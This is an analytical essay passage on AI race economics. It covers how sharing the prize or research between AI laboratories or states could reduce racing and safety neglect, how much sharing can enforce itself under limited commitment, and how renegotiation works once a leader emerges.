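Firms sometimes share research instead of the prize, and this can slow their work or speed it up. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin (1988) modelled two firms that do research to cut their production costs and then compete to sell the same product. A fraction of each firm's saving leaks to its rival, which benefits from the leak but loses sales because its competitor's costs have fallen. In their model, the net effect on the rival is proportional to twice the leaked fraction minus one. If less than half leaks, each firm's research hurts the other, so firms that cooperate do less research than firms that don't. They do more if over half leaks.

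AI laboratories learn a lot from one another's papers and former employees, but a rival's breakthrough would greatly harm them if the winner took nearly everything. Cooperation should therefore slow them down. Michael Katz (1986) found that industry-wide research agreements tend to benefit society when members compete little in selling their products and when they cooperate on basic research. A venture among AI rivals to develop a decisive product meets neither condition.

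Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang (1992) showed that the effect of a research venture also depends on what its members agree on. If they share every result but set their research budgets separately, each leaves the work to the others, and production costs fall more slowly than without a venture. If they also set their budgets jointly, costs fall fastest. A venture meant to slow AI would therefore have to limit research spending or leave it to each member, because members that maximised their joint profits might develop AI faster.

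SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip makers set up in 1987 with government support, provides some real-world evidence. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996) compared its members' research spending with that of other chip firms and estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' spending by about 9 percent, or $300 million a year. They concluded that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. Firms that avoid duplication can make the same discoveries for less money, so lower spending does not necessarily mean slower progress. AI laboratories that pooled their research could likewise use the compute they saved to go faster.

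### Skimping on safety

Rivals in a hurry may also neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as one's own, to 1, where it is as bad as disaster.

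Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the runner-up gets (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then also its payoff. It will hold back only if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, so the highest safety the leader can afford is

*s* = Δ / *e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

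With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would double that level.

A deal to share the prize lowers enmity directly. The next table shows how much this reduces the average risk of disaster between two rivals, using a formula that Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, take from the earlier paper. Capabilities range from 0 to 2, as in their standard case. (The step from shares of the prize to enmity is not in either paper.)

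| Winner gets | Loser gets | Risk if both are risk-neutral | Risk if both have logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 41% | 23% |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | 30% | 6% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 16% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% | 0% |

Risk aversion makes sharing much more effective. A party with logarithmic utility badly wants to avoid being left with 1 unit, so a promise of just 100 units removes nearly half the danger. But the zeros in the last row are too optimistic. Once neither team in the model cares who wins, neither has any reason to skimp on safety, whereas real developers would still have customers to serve and might not know how to make their systems safe.

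*Racing to the precipice* also reports the surprising result that information increases the danger. Teams that know they are nearly level will cut their safety precautions almost to nothing, while teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, cannot adjust their precautions to the gap between them. Bova and colleagues add that when enmity is low enough, knowing everyone's capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own. Since sharing lowers enmity, rivals have another reason to sign a sharing agreement before they publish their test results.

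### When a leader still wants the deal

Bova and colleagues apply the model to the Windfall Clause, under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes instead of to its rivals. Firms can gain from the pledge even if they value those causes less than their own profits. In the standard two-firm race, with enmity at 0.5, both firms gain by pledging the whole prize as long as they consider the donation at most about 40 percent as bad as disaster. The more dangerous the race, the less they need to like the causes, because the clause protects them from a greater risk.

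Even a firm that already knows it is ahead may want to sign. If the leader that could manage a safety of only 0.2 regards donations as 40 percent as bad as disaster, then by the paper's formula, pledging 87 percent of the prize would let it develop AI with complete safety. Its position would then be worth 0.65 instead of 0.2, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything. Insurance against losing is worth less to a firm as it pulls ahead, but protection from a reckless rival is still worth a lot while that rival is close behind.

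A firm whose lead is larger than its rival's enmity gains nothing from the clause, because it can already be fully safe without losing the race. Bova and colleagues also find that firms have little reason to abandon the clause during the race, though the winner might still break it afterwards.

There is little experimental evidence on whether people weigh danger in this way. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. A winner who had chosen unsafe development too often might lose everything. Raising the maximum chance of this from 60 to 90 percent made no clear difference to people's choices. Exploratory analyses instead linked unsafe choices to the rival's previous move, to whether the player was ahead or behind, and to the player's own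 first move. The experiment did not test prize-sharing, but if AI developers behave similarly, a deal that makes falling behind less painful may discourage unsafe development more than a warning about the danger would.

### A race among three laboratories

Gan estimates how much of the rush comes from competition for the prize. Gan models three laboratories during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Delay gives safety research more time, and the value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard.

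A laboratory will slow down only if the value of another month is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls this the racing hurdle. Its terms are as follows:

- *N* is the number of laboratories, here three.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent, which is the cost of receiving everything a month later. *N* multiplies it because a laboratory's own work produces only one *N*th of the industry's hazard. By slowing down, it bears the whole cost of its delay but removes only its own part of the danger.
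- κ measures how much a head start helps. At 0.075, each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5.
- *N* − 1 is the number of rivals from which a faster laboratory can take the prize.
- π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, here a half. Each laboratory keeps its part of the rest whoever wins.

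The hurdle comes to about 8.3 percent a month, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. If one rule set the same research share for all three, the laboratories would weigh the whole hazard against *r* alone and the hurdle would be just 0.25 percent. Gan calculates what follows in each case:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
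| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive (κ halved) | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule would lower the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. The contest's share is smaller if each laboratory already counts all the danger from its own research. The risk would then start at 33 percent, and removing the contest would account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because ignoring danger multiplies the effect of the contest. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

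Gan assumes the model's inputs, taking the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and choosing κ so that the model's laboratories spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. The model therefore cannot show that competition for the prize drives real laboratories this hard. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the difference when it is removed first, 20 percent when it is removed second and 44 percent on average. If the risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the neglected hazard would be enough by themselves to produce research at the assumed pace.

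### What sharing half the prize would do

Gan does not model prize-sharing, but its effect follows from the hurdle. Call the prize Π and the amount that each laboratory keeps in any case *B*. The prize's share of the total is then

π = Π / (Π + *NB*).

Suppose the laboratories agree beforehand to divide half the prize equally. They now compete for only Π/2, and each is guaranteed *B* + Π/2*N*. The total is still Π + *NB*, so π halves, from 0.5 to 0.25. Since κ and π enter the hurdle only as a product, halving π has the same effect as halving κ. The hurdle falls to 4.5 percent a month, research falls to about 8 percent of compute, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

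For a prize of 10,000 units, this deal would give the winner 6,667 units and each of the other two laboratories 1,667. It would reduce the risk almost as much as a common rule that delayed AI by up to 12 months, and it would not need inspectors to check how each laboratory used its compute. But the laboratories would have to believe during the race that the winner would pay.

Sharing the whole prize would reduce research to 0.33 percent of compute, the same level as without a contest. This is still above the common rule's 0.06 percent, because each laboratory would still ignore the harm its speed did to the others. If the risk at full speed were only 25 percent, sharing the whole prize would leave research at 5.2 percent and the risk at about 10 percent.

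A deal that slowed research could also be combined with more spending on safety. Gan finds that if all three laboratories had to raise their safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of compute, they would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same increase and no contest, the risk would fall to 8 percent.

### Sharing discoveries instead of the prize

Publishing discoveries could slow the laboratories even more than sharing the whole prize. Gan considers an ideal case in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and any research moves all of them into danger together. Each laboratory therefore takes the whole hazard into account, and they slow to the common rule's pace. In Kamien and colleagues' model, firms also did less research when they shared every result but set their own budgets. Real laboratories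 would publish late or withhold some results, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a leader that shares only some of its discoveries, on condition that a lagging state does no research of its own. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes. The lagging state gets technology without paying for the research, and both states avoid the accidents its experiments might have caused.

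Whether the deal works can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one of the draft's examples, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. When the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race, and when it is three or more, the leader is too sure of winning to share. Higher stakes can make agreement easier, because they give the leader more reason to buy off a distant rival. This kind of sharing therefore suits the period after a leader has emerged, when rivals can no longer insure each other on equal terms.

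Paying the laggard in cash can fail where sharing technology succeeds. A laggard that takes the money and stops research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. In the draft, this happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but decisive AI is still a long way off. Under a prize-sharing deal, the winner also promises money, and the payment is due after the loser can no longer threaten to race.

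### Progress that rivals cannot see

Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continually, and information then becomes useful because each can answer the other's acceleration. In their model, safety research advances at a speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop AI. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Let λ be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant hazard. The firms can keep to a safe pace if λ is at least

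(1 − *g*)(α − β),

but a permanent race at full speed is also an equilibrium unless λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Between these two thresholds, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

Profit-sharing can remove the bad outcome, a permanent race. In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the danger, λ, is 0.9. The thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so the firms might race or hold back. Suppose a deal gives the rival's profit a 20 percent weight in each firm's earnings. This extension is not in the paper, and it combines the profits by a geometric average to keep the model's form. Then α falls to 1.4 and β to 0.4. The upper threshold drops to 0.7, below λ, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. The lower threshold stays at 0.5. If the danger were below that, both firms would gain by racing ahead together, and sharing the profits would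 not stop them.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can build a secret lead before they deploy their new AI systems. Sharing helps here too. With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.9 whenever AI is ahead of safety research, their formulas imply that a safe pace can last without sharing only if the delay before deployment is shorter than about 0.6 of the model's time units. With the 20 percent share, a safe pace can last however long the delay is, because a secret lead is no longer worth the danger. A sharing deal might therefore make up for weak monitoring of research, as long as the firms cannot also hide their profits.

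### Free-riders and newcomers

Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only if every competitor signs, to stop rivals from benefiting from a safer race without joining the deal. But this lets any competitor block the deal, and one that expects to win easily may do so.

If the others sign a deal without the holdout, they may help it win. Suppose two of Gan's three laboratories slow down to 8 percent research and the third stays at 50 percent. The third will finish about 11 months earlier, which raises its chance of winning from 33 to 54 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls to about 60 percent, midway between the risk with no deal and the risk with a deal among all three. These figures come from applying Gan's formulas to a case that is not in the paper.

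Newcomers are a danger even if every existing rival signs. In Gan's model, a fourth laboratory raises the hurdle from 8.3 to 10.6 percent, and all four then devote as much compute to research as they can. If the newcomer joins and all four share half the prize, the hurdle is 5.8 percent, so the original three would be safer admitting it. But guaranteed equal shares would attract companies with no real chance of winning. The members could instead base shares on each company's capability when it joins, though companies would then race to improve their models before signing.

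### Competition law

Competition law normally forbids what laboratories do when they share profits so that nobody needs to hurry. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had fixed their prices and pooled their profits. The Court objected to the pooling because a fixed division of profits reduces the incentive to compete. Congress exempted struggling newspapers the following year.

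US antitrust officials treat some research agreements more leniently. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which they judge qualifying joint ventures and work on technical standards by a rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan's model supports treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but it does not show that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless. Fudenberg and Koh note the concern that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

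A deal that covered only profits above a very high threshold would be easier to defend, because the laboratories would still compete for ordinary customers. It would also do less to slow them until one of them neared that threshold. Two governments that signed a treaty would not need permission from a competition authority, but they might have to change their laws before their companies could take part.

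## How much sharing can enforce itself

A promise to share the gains from AI slows the race only if rivals expect the winner to keep it. When no court or other outside power can enforce the deal, each party stays in it only while staying is worth more to it than leaving. Economists call this limited commitment. Their models of it, which grew out of studies of wages and village life, show how much sharing is possible when the main penalty for breaking a promise is the loss of future help.

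### The condition for staying

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, model two households whose harvests vary. After each harvest, the luckier household can help the other, or it can keep everything and go without insurance from then on. It stays in the arrangement as long as

(utility now if it stays − utility now if it leaves) + expected future gains from staying ≥ −*P*.

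This is the participation constraint. *P* is any direct penalty for leaving, such as a scolding from the village council. The discount factor δ measures how much a household values future gains relative to present ones. A household with a δ of 0.9 values a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain today.

Forethought's coin toss becomes a model of this kind if the parties repeat it. In every period, chance picks afresh which of two rivals receives 100 units and which receives 25. Both have square-root utility, and the only penalty for leaving is that sharing stops for good. To equalise their holdings, the lucky party has to hand over 37.5 units, which lowers its utility that period from 10 to 7.91, a loss of 2.09. In each later period, sharing raises its expected utility from 7.5 to 7.91, a gain of 0.41. It therefore stays if

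0.41 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2.09,

which requires a δ of at least about 0.84. (The figures for this example follow from the participation constraint but are not in any of the papers.)

### Why the best deal is partial

Parties with a discount factor below 0.84 can share by agreeing on a smaller transfer. The lucky party then gives up less, and the unlucky one still benefits a great deal, because a party with only 25 units values the first few extra units most. The table shows the largest transfer that holds without enforcement. The last column gives each period's value to each party before the draw, as a guaranteed number of units.

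| Discount factor | Lucky party gives | Lucky party keeps | Value to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | nothing | 100 | 56.3 |
| 0.70 | 6.3 | 93.7 | 58.3 |
| 0.75 | 16.9 | 83.1 | 60.7 |
| 0.80 | 28.4 | 71.6 | 62.2 |
| 0.84 or more | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

At a discount factor of 0.75, the lucky party gives less than half of what equal shares would require, but the deal still achieves 72 percent of the available surplus. At discount factors below about 0.67, the lucky party gives up more in even a tiny transfer than it can expect to get back.

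The lucky party keeps more than half because it is the one that could gain by leaving. Ligon and colleagues prove a general rule for dividing the total. The parties keep the ratio of their marginal utilities unchanged from the previous period whenever they can, because a constant ratio insures them fully. If one of them would then leave, its share rises just enough to make staying as good as leaving. It keeps the larger share until the other party is tempted to leave.

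In one of the paper's examples, two households with logarithmic utility each have a 10 percent chance of losing half their income in any year. They can insure each other fully if δ is above 0.965, and not at all if it is below 0.855. Suppose each normally earns 100 units and δ is 0.95. Under the paper's rule, when only one household loses half its income, the other gives it 23.5 units instead of the 25 that would make them equal. In every normal year afterwards, the giver gets about 2 units back. These payments are like interest on a loan, except that they end as soon as the lender has a bad year alone. The roles then reverse, and neither household owes anything for the past.

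Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall found this rule in 1988, in a model of a worker who could quit and an employer who could fire. The wage stays fixed until one of them would do better in the open labour market, then changes just enough to keep that party from leaving. Stephen Coate and Martin Ravallion applied limited commitment to villages in 1993, but in their model, transfers between households depended only on the current harvests. Ligon and colleagues show that letting transfers also depend on the past makes more insurance possible, because a household that helps now can earn a larger share later.

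*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) studies two parties who have perfect information about each other but cannot bind themselves to a deal. It finds that if any full-insurance deal can hold between them, every efficient deal eventually becomes a full-insurance deal. Under full insurance, luck no longer affects either party's share, though one share may be larger than the other.

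A model that Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul published in 2000 is closer to an AI race. Two political parties alternate in power, and whichever governs can divide a fixed pie as it likes. Each takes less than it could while in office because it expects to lose office later. A party's share depends on its past support as well as its present strength.

### When the lead stops rotating

All of these models depend on the lead changing hands. In the coin-toss example with a δ of 0.95, equal sharing is secure if each toss is independent of the last. But if the leader's chance of staying ahead for another period exceeds about 86 percent, it does better by leaving, because it expects to give for too long before it needs help. Smaller transfers can still be sustained until that chance reaches about 95 percent.

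A risk that the lead will become permanent has a similar effect. Suppose again that there is a new draw each period, but with some chance that one party will receive the 100 units forever. That party will then leave, so the deal offers insurance only until then. Equal sharing fails once the chance exceeds about 12 percent per period, and all sharing fails above about 30 percent.

These limits suggest how long AI laboratories could share ordinary income without enforcement. Suppose two laboratories divide income in the same proportions as in the example and discount the future at 5 percent a year. Suppose also that the lead passes between them every 12 weeks on average, as it has among laboratories since early 2024. Equal sharing then holds as long as they expect to wait more than about seven months for one of them to gain a permanent lead. If they expect a shorter wait, the laboratory that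 is ahead will stop sharing equally.

Sharing can enforce itself only if the laboratories also don't know exactly when the contest will end. If they knew which period was the last and there were no direct penalties, the lucky laboratory would keep everything in that period. Nobody would then have a reason to share in the period before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier period, so nobody would share at all.

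A decisive strategic advantage is, by definition, a permanent lead. A side that has won the 10,000 units and owes half of them chooses between keeping 10,000 and keeping 5,000. Its patience makes no difference, because it expects no later draw in which it might need its rival's help. If the same prize came up in every period, two parties with logarithmic utility would share it equally with a discount factor as low as 0.15. Repetition can therefore sustain sharing even among very impatient rivals, but only while the lead can still change hands.

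### Evidence from Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on data from 1976 to 1981 on 106 households in three villages in southern India. The economist Robert Townsend had found that villagers insured one another fairly well but not completely. A household's share of the village's consumption would not depend on its own harvest under full insurance, and would move one for one with its share of village income if there were no sharing. The consumption share moved about 28 percent as much as the income share in Aurepalle, 12 percent in Shirapur and 13 percent in Kanzara.

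Fitted to these changes, the model predicted responses of 12.5 percent in Aurepalle and Shirapur and 13 percent in Kanzara. These predictions are close to the actual responses in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the actual response in Aurepalle. The model did better in a separate test that allowed for lasting differences between households. In all three villages, income explained almost none of its remaining errors. The estimated discount factors were between 0.85 and 0.95, with direct penalties close to zero, so the prospect of future help could account for most of the sharing.

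The same version of the model overstated inequality, predicting that rich households would consume more than they did. Fitting it to the level of each household's consumption reduced this error but created another, because predicted consumption then hardly responded to changes in income. That second version also required direct penalties worth between 12 and 21 percent of a household's consumption in every period. Villagers may well punish one another that severely, but the data do not show whether fear of punishment or hope of future help does more to sustain sharing.

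*Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* also found that, in groups as large as a village, the model implies that consumption responds more strongly to a rise in income than to a fall, which does not match the data. In small groups the two responses are equal, so the paper concludes that people share risk in groups much smaller than the typical village. An AI deal would have only a few parties, which counts in its favour. But a farmer with a good harvest has a reason to share it, because next year's may fail, and the winner of an AI race may have no such reason.

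### An experiment with paired players

In *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, Charness and Genicot (2008) tested the theory on 94 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their game had the same structure as the coin-toss example. In each round, both members of a pair received a fixed income, and one of them, picked at random, received 200 units more. Each could then give the other any amount, but they could not talk. The experimenters paid players for only one randomly chosen round, so players could not rely on good and bad rounds averaging out.

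After each round, the pair continued with a probability of 80 percent in some sessions and 90 percent in others. This probability served as the discount factor. When the fixed incomes were equal, full insurance required a transfer of 100 units. Across all pairs, lucky players in the 80 percent sessions gave 23.7 units on average and gave nothing in 35 percent of cases. In the 90 percent sessions, they gave 49.5 units on average and nothing in 24 percent of cases.

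Before the game, the researchers also offered each player a risky investment to measure how cautious they were. The table compares the model's predictions with the median transfers lucky players made when fixed incomes were equal.

| Players | Chance of another round | Predicted transfer | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More risk-averse | 80% | 12 | 20 |
| More risk-averse | 90% | 100 | 70 |
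| Less risk-averse | 80% | 0 | 15 |
| Less risk-averse | 90% | 31 | 20 |

Caution and the prospect of another round affected how much players gave in the direction the theory predicts, but less strongly. Some of the giving was probably generosity, but the experiment had no single-round games to show how much. Generosity alone would not explain why players gave twice as much when they were more likely to meet again.

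For a wide range of preferences, the theory predicts larger transfers when one player has a higher fixed income than the other. In the experiment, the average transfer from lucky players instead fell from 47.5 units to 34.2 when fixed incomes were 20 and 120 rather than 70 each. Charness and Genicot suggest that players with equal fixed incomes may coordinate more easily or identify with each other more. The drop is a bad sign for a deal between a rich laboratory and a poor one, although the behavior of students who stood to gain or lose about $12 is weak evidence about companies or governments. The experiment also tested sharing only when luck shifts between players, because no player could win a lead that lasted for the rest of the game.

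### What a substitute for repetition has to do

In Ligon and colleagues' model, a large enough direct penalty makes full insurance possible even when neither side expects future help. If the parties won't deal with each other repeatedly, the agreement therefore needs a penalty that deters a party from leaving once it no longer needs its rival. In the running example, a winner that owes half the prize will pay only if it expects to lose at least 5,000 units by refusing, a far heavier penalty than those estimated for Indian villages. If the winner owes just 1 percent, which already gives both sides most of a tenfold gain, the threat of losing 100 units is enough.

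Forethought discusses several ways of creating such a cost for states. Each works by a different route and fails in a different place.

### Balanced growth under mutual monitoring

The two powers could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither ever gets far enough ahead to take everything. If one grew too fast or tried to take more than its share, the other would retaliate while it still could. This would make their rivalry a repeated game again instead of a contest for one final prize. Forethought lists three conditions for this to work: each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

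Arms control is a partial precedent. The SALT and START treaties limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, and both sides used satellites and inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences as well, so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other and had less to gain from an attack. Two AI powers might likewise keep the ability to disable each other's AI systems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed a version of this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in 2025.

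The balance can deter a grab without making it impossible. If a side holds 5,000 units and a grab would leave it with either 10,000 or 1, it faces the same choice as a side deciding between an even split and the race. With logarithmic utility, it will try to take everything only if its chance of success is above about 92 percent.

Sharing enforced by the threat of retaliation is vulnerable to secret breaches, because a rival that learns of a breach only after it has become decisive can no longer retaliate. Forethought warns that a power might secretly amass the key technologies for a breakaway, whereas it could not easily hide a missile field from satellites. Balanced growth also requires the stronger side to hold back from the start, which it will be reluctant to do if it already expects to win.

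### AI systems that bind their owners

A government could hand some decisions to an AI system and give up the power to overrule it. The system could be designed to retaliate against a rival's breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" was a crude device of this kind, meant to launch a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead. An AI system could instead match its response to the size of the breach. A system could also be designed to damage its own country if that country broke the deal.

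The self-damaging version most closely matches the penalty *P* in the village model. To enforce an even split, it would have to be able to destroy half of what the winner gained. Installing such a system is frightening, because an error could set it off when nobody had broken the deal. A system that enforced a 1 percent share could be far less destructive.

Both versions depend on inspection. China would need to know that the American system would punish the United States and had no hidden off switch. Forethought points out that this moves the problem of observation from a rival's weapons to the workings of its commitment device. The device would also have to withstand its owner's later AI systems, which might be much more capable than anything available when the two sides signed. Even if neither side could disable the device alone, it might not stop them from changing the terms together.

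### A jointly built enforcer

The two powers could jointly build an enforcer instead of inspecting each other's devices. Forethought imagines an impartial military force strong enough to deter either side from breaking the deal and controlled by AI systems bound to uphold it. States have never managed to create such a force, partly because whoever captured it would control everyone else. Forethought hopes an AI-controlled force could avoid this problem, because the two powers could in principle design its motives to be easy to verify and hard to tamper with.

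That hope depends on technology that does not yet exist. Both governments would need a trustworthy test of what an AI system will do in a crisis it has never faced. Each would also have to believe that the other's engineers had not built in a secret way to take control.

The enforcer also has to keep growing, because a force that can deter two powers with 10 units each will not deter a power with 10,000. The powers would therefore have to keep supplying it with chips, energy and better AI, and the side about to win would have the strongest reason to stop. An enforcer with its own income would be harder to cut off, but also harder to correct if it went wrong.

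### Merged projects

A party that has merged with others can take less with it if it leaves. Members of the European Union gradually combined their trade policy and competition rules, and many also combined their currencies. One explicit aim was to make them so dependent on one another that conflict would be harder to imagine. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed in 2025 that major powers develop frontier AI jointly, which would apply the same principle to a technology they might otherwise race to build.

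Losing a joint project is a penalty only if neither partner can carry on well without the other. If the chips were in one country and the engineers in the other, a partner that walked out would have to rebuild half the project. If either could leave with a copy of the model and enough chips to run it, it would lose little by leaving, and the project might even have taught the weaker partner how to compete. The partners would therefore have to keep the essential parts divided between them, even though this would make the project somewhat less efficient.

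Merging also takes time. The members of the European Union came to depend on each other over decades. Rivals who expected AI to become decisive within a few years would have to put their most valuable technology under joint control long before they had much reason to trust each other.

### Escrow and cross-held shares

Escrow means leaving assets with a third party, who hands them over when the agreed conditions are met. In the village model, a household likely to be tempted to break the deal can post a similar bond by giving some of its assets to others beforehand. But savings can also weaken a deal, because a household with a full granary has less to fear from losing its neighbours' help.

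As Forethought notes, escrow cannot hold wealth that nobody owns yet. Each power in the running example has only 10 units today, so even if it deposited all of them, breaking its promise would forfeit only the equivalent of a thousandth of the prize. But a small deposit is still useful. If each side deposited 5 units and the loser recovered nothing except the winner's deposit, the loser would end up with 6 units instead of 1. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, this would raise the value of each side's position from 100 units to about 245. The third party holding the deposits would have to be out of the winner's reach, which rules out almost everyone if the winner has a decisive strategic advantage.

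Laboratories could exchange shares before they know who will win. If two laboratories each owned half of the other, each would receive half the winner's profits, and the winner's managers would not have to decide after winning whether to pay the loser. Unlike a deposit, the shares would grow in value with the prize. The loser would also already own them, so it would not have to rely on a promise of income from future contracts.

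The winner's managers could still try to strip the shares of their value. They might move the best model into a new company, issue more shares to themselves, or use the AI's output internally without recording a profit. Courts can stop much of this as long as they can enforce their rulings against the company. Competition authorities might also object to the exchange of shares, as they would to pooled profits. States have no shares to exchange. They could hold stakes in each other's laboratories, but any state could end that arrangement by nationalising the laboratories on its territory.

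### Signing a deal that may not hold

The parties can combine these devices, and Forethought observes that a deal can be worth signing even if it might fall apart. In the running example, if each side is equally likely to win and there is only an even chance that the winner will honour an equal split, the deal is still worth about 707 guaranteed units to each side, seven times as much as no deal.

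A side that relies on the promise too early can end up worse off. Suppose it slows its own research after signing, and its chance of winning falls from 50 percent. If the winner is 50 percent likely to pay, signing still benefits that side unless its chance of winning falls below about 7.5 percent. If the winner is only 10 percent likely to pay, signing leaves it worse off once its chance of winning falls below about 45 percent. (These figures use Forethought's payoffs but are not in its paper.) A weak promise is therefore useful as insurance, but it doesn't justify accepting a much lower chance of winning.

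## Renegotiation once a leader emerges

A party that pulls ahead can get more out of a sharing deal without breaking it, by threatening to leave. Its rival may then accept a smaller share because it would get even less in a race. Such a renegotiation is harder to prevent than a breach, because both parties consent to the new terms and penalties for breach therefore don't apply.

Suppose the United States and China agree to an even split when each is equally likely to win, and later evidence raises the American chance of winning to 95 percent. The United States now values racing as much as a guaranteed 6,310 units, but the deal promises it only 5,000. China values racing as much as a guaranteed 1.6 units. If the United States threatens to race, China is better off offering almost anything that will keep the United States in the deal.

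Courts sometimes refuse to enforce concessions of this kind. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen signed on in San Francisco for a season's work at $50 or $60 each, plus a payment for every salmon. Once in Alaska, they stopped work and demanded $100. The company's superintendent agreed because he could not find replacements in time. An American appeals court later ruled that the company owed only the original wage, because the men had promised nothing new in return. A laboratory that gave in to a rival's pressure might make the same argument, but a government would have no court to hear it.

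### How far the terms move

Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) models how a buyer and a seller revise a contract. They agree on a price before they know what a good will cost to make or what it will be worth to the buyer. Both later learn the cost and the value, but neither can prove them to a court, so the contract cannot depend on them. Either can also refuse to trade, and the court cannot tell which of them refused.

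The parties keep the original price unless one of them would rather not trade at it, in which case they change it just enough to make that party willing. Suppose they agreed on a price of 100, but the seller's cost turns out to be 130 and the buyer values the good at 200. They raise the price to 130, not to 165, which would divide the gain equally.

Under this rule, the American share would rise from 5,000 to 6,310 units and China would keep 3,690. Ligon and colleagues' villagers revise their shares in the same way. But the United States might insist on bargaining as if the two had never signed. If they then split the surplus equally, the United States would get about 8,154 units and China about 1,846.

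Each government can work this out at the start, when it doesn't know which side will be ahead. The table shows what a deal is then worth to each of them, as a guaranteed number of units. (The figures use Forethought's formulas, but its paper does not calculate the value of a deal that the parties will reopen.)

| Leader's chance when the deal reopens | Worth at signing if the leader gets just enough to stay | Worth at signing if they halve the surplus afresh |
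|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 4,587 |
| 95% | 4,825 | 3,880 |
| 99% | 2,833 | 2,052 |
| 99.9% | 953 | 679 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

A binding even split would be worth 5,000 units to each side, and no deal would be worth 100. Even if the two sides expect to renegotiate from scratch once one has a 95 percent chance of winning, the deal keeps most of its value, provided the leader bargains with some restraint. If the leader could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at that point, it would keep nearly everything, and the deal would be worth only about 126 units to each side at signing. The deal adds nothing only if the news makes the winner certain, because until then the leader will still give up some of the gains to avoid the risk of losing.

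The last column also shows what the two sides would get if they negotiated only after the news. Signing early achieves nothing if every renegotiation starts afresh, but it helps when the original terms stand until someone has a credible reason to leave. At 90 percent, the United States values racing at 3,981 units, less than the 5,000 it gets from the agreement, so a threat to leave would not be credible. At 95 percent, the threat is credible, but a penalty worth 1,310 guaranteed units would remove it. At 99 percent, the penalty would have to be worth 4,120.

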